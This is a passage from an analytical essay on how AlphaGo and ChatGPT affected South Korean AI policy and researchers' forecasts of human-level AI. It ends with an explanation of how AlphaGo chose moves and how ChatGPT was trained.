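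Others worried about jobs. *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by two World Bank specialists, describes the ministry's strategy as a response to soaring public attention, but deals mostly with jobs and inequality. In March, the trade ministry had promised to set up a consultative committee on ethical problems and job insecurity.

Officials mostly feared falling behind. In May 2016, the government added AI to its national technology strategy, ETNews reported. It wanted language and image recognition on the market by 2018 and AI on show at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. This was a sensible programme for a country worried about its electronics industry, but it did not address the fear that AlphaGo's successors would turn against people.

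Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, argues that vague language helped one match support such different concerns. The World Economic Forum had promoted the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" shortly before the match, and Koreans soon used that phrase and "AlphaGo shock" together. Because both were ambiguous, people could misunderstand one another and still agree that the country needed more AI. Lee Dong-wook's relabelled projects fit this account. A laboratory that had been working on sensors could present its work as a response to AlphaGo, and few people had a definition strict enough to object.

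In the terms used for China, South Korea had a Sputnik moment about its rivals. Some citizens may have had one about machines in general, but the government did not base its policy on that.

### What became of the programme

The institute opened in October 2016, and on 27 December the government followed it with a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society". *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) discusses both the plan and how the Go match had spread AI vocabulary to the general public. SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute, lists the plan next to American, Chinese and Japanese ones from the same year. All four plans came after the match in Seoul, so they don't prove that South Korea would have acted without it. But the US government had plenty of other reasons to write an AI strategy, and a Korean government that saw its competitors publishing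 strategies would probably have wanted one too.

Park lost office in March 2017 after a corruption scandal, and the next government made its own plans. The institute was still running in April 2019, when its director, Kim Jin-hyung, gave a talk on software policy. By then it was called the AI Research Institute. The promised sums also grew. OpenGov Asia reports a May 2018 plan to spend 2.2 trillion won on AI research and infrastructure by 2022. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) promises 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget alone, 50% more than in 2019.

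Critics thought this activity had achieved little. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post in 2017 that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match, and that the country had not trained enough engineers. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at the technical university KAIST, saw "little change" but thought government, business and the media had at least begun to see why AI mattered.

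The complaint about engineers held up better than the idea that the government lost interest, since its budgets kept rising. Asia Business Daily's *Training 1,000 AI Professionals*, on the ministry's plans for 2020, cites a survey that rated the competitiveness of AI talent against a US score of 10. South Korea scored 5.2, behind China at 8.1 and Japan at 6. Employers were filling only about four in ten AI jobs. More funding could not quickly produce more researchers with doctorates, because a school-leaver needs most of a decade to earn one.

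### After ChatGPT

South Korean companies already had AI technology of their own when ChatGPT was released. At a government event in September 2023, researchers from LG, Naver and KT said the country had started late but already had a very large AI model of its own. Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'* reports that the government promised 909 billion won for the next year at the event. "Normalization" meant bringing AI into everyday life, an aim that would have made little sense for AlphaGo.

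By April 2024, the sum for everyday AI that year was 710 billion won, according to Smart City Korea's *AI 일상화에 올해 7100억 원 투입* (2024). If this was the same programme, its funding had fallen by a fifth. The government also launched an AI strategy council with business leaders, set the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers, and presented AI as a remedy for low growth and a low birth rate. These measures do not look like a reaction to a shock. The annual sums were smaller than the 1.7 trillion won promised for 2020, although that figure included data and networks.

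The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) calls South Korea the first country with a comprehensive AI law fully in force, since the European Union passed its law earlier but postponed part of it. The Korean act sets extra safety requirements for systems that exceed a certain amount of computing power, and requires companies to manage risks in ten "high-impact" areas such as hiring, healthcare and energy.

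The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* cites two domestic scandals, neither involving ChatGPT, as examples of the harm lawmakers wanted to reduce. In 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, a Korean company suspended its chatbot Iruda within two weeks of launch over its abusive language. In 2024, people on the messaging service Telegram used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls. But the law also sets a threshold for computing power that singles out very large models whatever they do, and legislators had little reason to write such a rule before ChatGPT made those models famous.

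### DeepSeek, an export ban and the money of 2025 and 2026

The large sums came later, in a plan for computing power, Korean AI models and training that a presidential committee took up on 20 February 2025. 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025) begins its explanation of the plan with the "DeepSeek storm", the excitement over the Chinese model released a month earlier. It describes the storm as opening a new phase of competition in which South Korea could find an opportunity. The committee put Korean models more than a year behind American ones. Asia Business Daily's *Overwhelming Investment and Talent in the U.S. and China* lists the main promises as 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, and about 1 trillion won for talent and basic technology. The newspaper doubted whether the plan was feasible.

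DeepSeek's success worried the committee but also encouraged it. AlphaGo and ChatGPT had shown that rich American companies were ahead, but DeepSeek showed that a latecomer like South Korea could nearly catch up.

The government now pays Korean teams to build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. In August 2026 it cut the number of teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. LG and SK Telecom companies had also backed the shared institute of 2016, but are now competing with each other. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that the three teams will receive GPUs that would cost about 120 billion won to rent for six months. That is nearly as much as the state's whole AI research budget for 2016.

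A fourth team, Motif Technologies, did not advance because evaluators found its model less useful in practice, although officials called its technology world-class. The benchmark tests were worth 40 points, and the four teams averaged 22.5. The ministry will choose two winners early in 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출* (박, 2026).

Ha Jung-woo, who had been one of the speakers in September 2023 as a Naver executive, became the top official on the president's AI strategy council in August 2026. At his first press conference, he cited the risk of US export controls as a reason for Korean models. The United States had put such a control on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June, and Ha warned that these controls could return at any time. He was worried that Washington might cut Koreans off from the best American models. ChatGPT's launch had given no reason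 for this worry, since anyone in Seoul with an internet connection could try it in 2022. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha also wanted to review whether the foundation model project was still viable.

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has also promised all 51 million residents a free chatbot in December 2026, with no usage limits and running on Korean models. This policy owes the most to ChatGPT, because it is in effect a public version of the same product. Haggard thinks the government will "almost certainly" deliver it on time, but his employer distributes the article on behalf of a South Korean state institute, which is a reason to trust his prediction slightly less. He puts the science ministry's planned AI spending for 2027 at 9.4 trillion won, up 84% from 2026.

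| Announced | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 1 trillion won | AI research over five years |
| May 2018 | 2.2 trillion won | AI research and infrastructure to 2022 |
| 2019 | 1.7 trillion won | Data, networks and AI in one year |
| September 2023 | 909 billion won | Everyday AI in one year |
| April 2024 | 710 billion won | Everyday AI in one year |
| September 2026 | 9.4 trillion won | The science ministry's AI spending in one year |

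The categories differ too much for exact comparison, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT alone was not enough to cause a large increase in spending. Such an increase should have appeared in the 2024 budgets. Spending instead jumped after DeepSeek, a change of president, and the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025. The government's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), cites both countries' plans.

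ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in what the government buys. In 2016 the government was funding brain science and hoping for better image recognition. It now wants a Korean language model that can do almost anything and that everyone will use. It seems that ChatGPT set this goal and later events determined how much South Korea would spend on it. One could also credit ChatGPT indirectly with the later spending, since DeepSeek's model was a chatbot of the kind ChatGPT had made popular. But the same reasoning would credit ChatGPT with nearly every AI policy since 2022, which is too broad a claim to be useful.

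Even the new target is mostly about South Korea's rank. The action plan's goal is to become one of the top three AI powers, and Ha talks about joining the leading group of model developers.

### Ten years after the match

Hassabis returned to Seoul in April 2026 for the tenth anniversary and met President Lee, who wants DeepMind's help in reaching the top three. Financial News' *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), an editorial published that day, welcomed the partnership but argued that South Korea had responded slowly over the previous decade and remained a latecomer, despite its excellent information technology and its place at the epicentre of the AlphaGo shock. The columnist Cho Youngcheol had made much the same criticism in Asia Business Daily's *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'*, asking why the country had failed to make full use of the "Lee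 Sedol effect".

An earlier column in the same newspaper, Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT* (June 2023), was more positive, concluding that South Korea had not wasted the seven years between the two systems. But its evidence was thin. The columnist had asked ChatGPT, which described the country as a leader in the global AI market, and also cited praise that OpenAI's chief executive gave Korean start-ups during a visit.

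The government pledged a trillion won within two days of the last game. Critics who call it slow are right if they mean the results the pledge was supposed to produce, above all engineers and competitive models. But they compare South Korea with the United States and China, which have far more people and money, and third place behind those two would meet the government's own goal.

Critics of the present boom sound much like those of 2016 and 2017. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble* counts 14 AI projects that the government exempted from feasibility studies, and describes ministries competing for the same work. Yoo (2026) complains in *Turning AI promises into lasting capabilities* that confusion over the national model programme has left it unclear how officials make decisions or will measure success.

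Taegyun Lim, a researcher on the Harvard Korea Institute's project *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* (2026), separates "developmental" policies, which promote AI, from "regulatory" ones, which govern how people build and use it. Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT, nearly all of the government's AI policies were developmental. Since ChatGPT it has pursued both kinds, but not equally. For 2027 it plans to spend 15.2 billion won on AI safety technology, less than 0.2% of the science ministry's planned AI spending.

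## Did either event shorten forecasts of human-level AI?

In the weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, machine-learning researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, they gave the same chance by 2060. By October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, that date had moved to 2047. AlphaGo therefore had no visible effect on researchers' forecasts, but something between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 shortened them considerably. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, though GPT-4 came out in the same period, and the volunteer forecasters who follow AI most closely had already made their forecasts much shorter before ChatGPT's release.

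### Five surveys in order

The best picture of opinion before AlphaGo comes from a poll that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median answer was 2040. That figure depends heavily on people who had attended conferences on AGI, who gave 72 of the answers and whose median was also 2040. The other three groups, which included 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, had medians of 2048 or 2050.

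The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI happened to start seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, and ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they reported that respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, by 2061.

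HLMI as this survey defines it is a higher bar than a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, so it should arrive later. The two surveys also asked different kinds of people, so the later date doesn't mean that AlphaGo made researchers more cautious. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) examined whether recent successes in deep learning had brought expectations forward since Müller and Bostrom's poll, and found no sign that they had. The median forecast was 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists.

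Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a third large survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). It used forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The survey changed the wording again, asking when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The answer was 2060.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the Expert Surveys, used the 2016 definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) again in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey drew 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August, four months before ChatGPT's release. The resulting forecast for HLMI was 2059, which the project later corrected to 2060 after improving its data cleaning. AI Impacts describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because respondents now expected HLMI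 in 37 years instead of 45, but six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys.

The forecast changed when Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The new survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

| When | Who answered | What machines must do | Even chance by |
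|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| May–June 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 296 machine-learning authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | As in 2016 | 2060 |
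| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from a wider range of AI venues | As in 2016 | 2047 |

Differences of a year or two in this table are too small to be meaningful. In the Expert Surveys, each person gives three points, such as the number of years until they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average passes 50%. Other ways of combining the answers give different years. For the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues' main method gives 2061, Zhang and colleagues' gives 2058, and the median of individual answers is 2057. The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 is well within this four-year range, but a thirteen-year change is well outside it.

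### What nobody measured in March 2016

No one surveyed the same group of researchers in February 2016, before AlphaGo's match, and again in April, so there is no direct measure of whether the match changed their forecasts. The researchers who gave 2061 after the match might have given 2070 before it. The 2012–13 poll can't serve as a baseline because it used an easier definition of human-level AI and included many AGI enthusiasts.

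Zhang and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after comparison. They recontacted everyone who had answered in 2016, used the original definition of HLMI, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. Their forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be chance, and both surveys came after the Seoul match. But if AlphaGo had been slowly persuading researchers that general AI was near, this group's forecast should have moved earlier.

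The Expert Surveys of 2016 and 2022 mostly reached different people. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article on how well the respondents had predicted, puts the share of repeat respondents at about 6%. An unchanged average could therefore result from older researchers who had come to expect human-level AI sooner and newcomers who were more sceptical. I know of no evidence for that, and the two effects would cancel almost exactly only by coincidence.

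### How researchers could be surprised by Go and keep their dates

Researchers overestimated how long it would take a computer to beat the best Go players. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed about ten years in an interview with Wired, but AlphaGo did it two years later.

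However, a forecast for HLMI depends on when machines master the last task, and few researchers thought that task would be Go. In the 2016 survey, the respondents who considered mathematics expected machines to need another 43 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, nearly as long as the forecast for HLMI itself. Someone who holds that view could see machines master Go ten years early and leave their HLMI forecast unchanged.

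Grace and colleagues also asked 42 of their respondents when a Go program would beat the best players after only as much practice as a human champion gets. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 in his life. The median answer was 17.6 years, or late 2033. These researchers had just seen a machine win at Go, but they still thought that learning the game as efficiently as Lee was a long way off. On this view, AlphaGo had won with two thousand times as much practice as Lee, and most tasks people do for a living don't allow that much practice.

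A reasonable objection is that researchers who were wrong by most of a decade about one task are probably wrong about others, and should make all their forecasts a little earlier. Some may have done so before they took the survey. Two-thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, so they may have seen AlphaGo as part of a speed-up they had already allowed for.

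### The gap between Asia and North America

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The medians for China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, were 28 and 76 years. AlphaGo's match made its deepest impression in East Asia, so it may have contributed to this gap, but the figures alone don't show that it did.

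The survey can't show that AlphaGo caused the gap between Asian and North American forecasts. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they took their first degree, and many graduates of Asian universities were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. Nobody had measured the gap before the match, so it may have been just as wide in 2015. The two groups also gave almost the same date for automating truck driving, about ten years off, but differed by 64 years on the automation of all jobs. Anyone who attributes the gap to AlphaGo would have to explain why the match changed forecasts for the distant future but not for the next decade.

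The gap also persisted for years after AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with Asian first degrees expected human-level AI in about half the time that North American graduates did. In 2023 the Asian graduates' forecast date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. This looks more like a lasting difference in outlook, or in how people read the question, than a reaction to the match.

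### The thirteen years between 2022 and 2023

The evidence for a real change in 2023 is much stronger. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definition of HLMI and were only fourteen months apart. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the opinions of respondents from the original two closely matched the rest. Newcomers excited by ChatGPT can't explain the result either, because the survey went to people who had published in 2022, and nearly all of them must have been in the field before ChatGPT came out.

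The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Half the respondents gave a number of years for each of three probabilities of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the other half gave a probability for each of three dates. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Both figures are below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so the question wording can't explain the whole drop.

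Another group of researchers answered a question about when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds much like asking when they could do every task. Their forecast was 2116, down from 2164. Forecasts thus shortened by 48 years for occupations but by only 13 for tasks. Because the phrasing matters this much, a researcher's answer of "2047" is better read as a sign of mood than as a reliable date.

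Forecasts for particular tasks changed by an average of only one year. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and found that 21 had moved earlier and 11 had moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI forecasts on the tasks machines still couldn't do, such a small change would not have shifted those forecasts by thirteen years. They seem to have changed their minds about general AI as a whole.

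Surprise can't fully explain the difference between the two events either. In 2016, researchers expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay in 9.6 years, or early 2026. ChatGPT could produce a fair attempt at one in late 2022, about three years earlier than expected. AlphaGo beat its forecast by much more, but the expected date for HLMI did not change.

The survey is good evidence that the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' expectations, but it doesn't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in those fourteen months. OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released rival chatbots. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and many leading researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction. A respondent in October 2023 might have been thinking of any of these.

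### Researchers who changed their minds in public

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote on Facebook that the win, unlike Deep Blue's victory or self-driving cars, was a sign that little time remained before AGI. It alarmed him because it suggested that human intelligence might be less complicated than people supposed, and that existing algorithms had already reached some of its foundations. He didn't think AlphaGo's method would itself lead to AGI.

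In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games and overtook its predecessors within days, supported his long-held view that AI could improve very fast. That month he also published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay arguing that no event would make it respectable to say AGI was close. He was already convinced that AGI was coming and dangerous, so his reaction is weak evidence of how the average researcher reacted. It does show that someone could draw a general lesson from Go, and could do so from the technical paper, six weeks before the televised match.

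The best-known changes of mind in 2023 came from people who had previously worried much less about AI. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind both AlphaGo and ChatGPT. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He now expected AGI in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the prize, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and Hinton had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

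The third winner, Yann LeCun, did not follow them. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a similar view about current approaches. AI has advanced a great deal since that report in March 2025, but it shows that most of these researchers were still unconvinced after two years of chatbots. Hinton and Bengio became famous for changing their minds partly because it was unusual to do so.

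Both men also spoke after the release of GPT-4, so their statements have the same weakness as the survey. Only forecasts recorded month by month can show what people thought just before ChatGPT.

### How much of the change came before ChatGPT?

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and are scored on accuracy, has two long-running questions about AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes both. The weaker AGI is a single system that can, among other things, do the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and explore every room of an old video game. The stronger one must also survive a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. Neither is HLMI, and one reader of the forecasts warned in 2022 that the tasks for the weaker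 AGI were already almost solved.

| Date of forecast | Weaker AGI | Stronger AGI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033–2036 | |
| Late October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The first sharp drop came in April 2022. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted on 12 April that the Metaculus date for the weaker definition of AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Within a week it was 2033, according to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post links the drop to three announcements: DALL-E 2, which generated images from text; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose makers showed that developers had been using computing power inefficiently. The public could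 not freely use any of them at the time.

The October figures are the Metaculus dates from a month before ChatGPT, as recorded in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament. A 2023 World Economic Forum article by the researcher Max Roser, *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, also gives 2040 for AGI as of November 2022. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weaker date moved almost 17 years earlier, and about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT. The stronger date moved about 26 years earlier, and 17 of those came before ChatGPT. Counted in years, most of the shortening happened before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not cause it.

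Counting years slightly understates ChatGPT's effect, though, because a date that is already close has less room to move. In the spring of 2022, the stronger form of AGI was forecast to be about 35 years away. By October the forecast wait had halved to 17 or 18 years, and by the following spring it had halved again, to about eight and a half. Proportionally, the wait shrank as much in the months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as in the months before.

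The weight these forecasts deserve depends on who made them. The number of people answering the weaker question grew from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's post, so part of the April drop may have come from new arrivals with shorter timelines. Astral Codex Ten also raises the worry that many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Fear could have spread through this small community without any new evidence. The forecast date for the weaker question had also been near 2032 in the summer of 2020, soon after GPT-3, before drifting back to 2047, so some of the 2022 revision only returned forecasters to their earlier view.

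On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, asked whether the falling dates might be the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never ring. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post tried to identify when the dates began to fall. One saw the forecast date move later through 2021 and then start falling that December, months before the April announcements and with no obvious cause. Another fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found the date moving closer by 16 years per year, a trend that, if continued, would have put the arrival of AGI at 31 October 2023. Such a steady trend is itself a flaw in a forecast, since good forecasters would have noticed it and made the whole revision at once.

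Other careful forecasters also shortened their timelines before ChatGPT. Metaculus' *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence* (2020) asked users to predict what date the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The users' final prediction was May 2035. In July 2022, five months before ChatGPT, the top forecasters' answer was June 2030. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long and influential forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy, moved her median for "transformative" AI from 2050 to 2040. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten recalled that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

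The ordinary researchers in the Expert Survey, by contrast, still put HLMI at 2060 when they answered between June and August 2022, after DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla had come out. Perhaps many of them hadn't yet read the papers. But language models had been visibly improving since GPT-3 two years earlier, and the average researcher's forecast didn't move until the year when everyone was talking about chatbots. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed the minds of the broad field and the public, while people who forecast AGI as a hobby or profession had mostly begun shortening their forecasts before either was released.

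### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The Metaculus date for the stronger form of AGI fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, then stopped falling. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the question from 26 February 2026 gives a date of April 2033, a year and a half later than the forecast from spring 2023. Company leaders expect AGI sooner. In October 2026, Hassabis said it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

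The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts over the course of 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

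Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they wrote that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

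The main reason Lifland and colleagues gave was a report by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November.

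They then extrapolated several trends, including the quality of AI's research judgement and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Most of these methods pointed to 2027, but one, based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them, pointed to mid-2028. The methods agree partly because they draw on similar information about one company, so together they provide weaker support than the same number of independent methods would. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would change the overall conclusion.

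This evidence was an estimate of the pace of work inside a single company. The public couldn't watch it as they had watched AlphaGo, or try it at home as they could ChatGPT. Yet it shifted these forecasters' predictions more in three months than anything else had that year. Their target is also easier to reach than HLMI, which includes physical jobs such as wiring a house. Even so, the researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave HLMI itself a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

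## Was ChatGPT stronger evidence of general intelligence than AlphaGo?

ChatGPT was the stronger evidence, mainly because a single trained system could attempt almost any task that a person could put into words. AlphaGo only played Go, and it relied on features of the game that most human work lacks. However, its method was useful well beyond Go, and developers have since built parts of it into language models. Researchers who kept their predicted dates for AGI after the Seoul match had good reasons, but they could probably have learned a little more from it.

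### How AlphaGo chose a move

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, so a program that examined every possible continuation would face roughly 250^150, or 10^360. Silver and colleagues reduced this search by designing AlphaGo to look mainly at promising moves and to estimate who was winning without examining every way the game could end. It used one neural network for each task.

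The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human had played. In positions it had not seen before, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against older versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

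The value network estimates who is winning. Training it on every position from complete human games worked badly. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind then had the self-trained copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the final result.

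Tree search combines the two networks. Before each move, AlphaGo explored many possible lines of play. At each position along a line, it took the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier explorations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For example, a move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried 99 times gets a bonus of 0.4/100, or 0.004. A less obvious move with P = 0.05 and four tries gets 0.05/5, or 0.01, so the search will try it next unless its results have been worse.

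When its search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it twice. The first score was the value network's estimate, and the second was the result of playing the game out with a cruder but much faster policy. AlphaGo averaged the two and updated the record of every move that led to the position. After searching, it played the move it had tried most often.

The most famous product of this process is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, that players learn to make such a move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought AlphaGo's operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years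 Later* that this figure came from the network trained to imitate people. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played the move.

### What AlphaGo needed from Go

AlphaGo's self-play training needs fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear score. The rules of Go never change and everything is visible on the board, so a computer can play a whole game by itself and learn as much from it as from a real one. This let DeepMind generate 30 million games without a human opponent. The program received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

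Most work lacks at least one of the features that made Go suitable for AlphaGo's training, which were unlimited repetition, an exact simulation, and a quick, undisputed result. A hospital can't treat the same patient 30 million times to see which drug works best, and a simulated patient is only as accurate as the medical knowledge used to build it. A head teacher who changes the school timetable may wait years to see the effect, and parents may still disagree about whether it was an improvement.

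### How ChatGPT can attempt so many tasks

A language model starts out much like AlphaGo's policy network, by learning to predict what a person did next. But it learns from a vast range of text, one word or piece of a word at a time, rather than from Go positions.

A model trained only this way is good at continuing text but not at doing what someone asks. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers make it more useful by training it on examples of good answers, then on people's preferences between answers. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network to predict how people would rate a reply, then adjusted the chatbot to earn higher ratings. This was reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial-and-error training AlphaGo did in self-play, but with a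 predicted human rating in place of a win.

A user can ask ChatGPT to rewrite a recipe for four so that it feeds ten, draft a firm but polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and explain what a doctor meant by "idiopathic", without anyone retraining the model between requests. Its training text contained recipes, complaint letters and medical glossaries, and each request becomes the start of a text, which the model continues. Training on prediction also encourages skills such as multiplying quantities, because a network that has learned something about multiplication will predict the next word of a rescaled recipe better than one that hasn't.

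AlphaGo couldn't have received these requests, because its input was a board of 19 by 19 lines and its output was a point on that board. To use AlphaGo's method to write letters to landlords, DeepMind would have needed rules for what counts as a valid letter, a simulated landlord to receive millions of them, and a way to decide whether each letter had succeeded.

Attempting a task is different from doing it well, of course, and the ChatGPT of 2022 could easily get the amount of flour wrong.

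### A general system or a general method?

Someone could accept all of this and still think AlphaGo was a large step towards AGI, because a method can be general even if each system it produces is narrow. DeepMind spent the next four years removing the parts of AlphaGo specific to Go.

| Program | What DeepMind no longer supplied | What it still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games | The rules of Go and the result of each game |
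| AlphaZero (2018) | A design meant only for Go | The rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess), and the result |
| MuZero (2020) | The rules | A game to practise on and its score |

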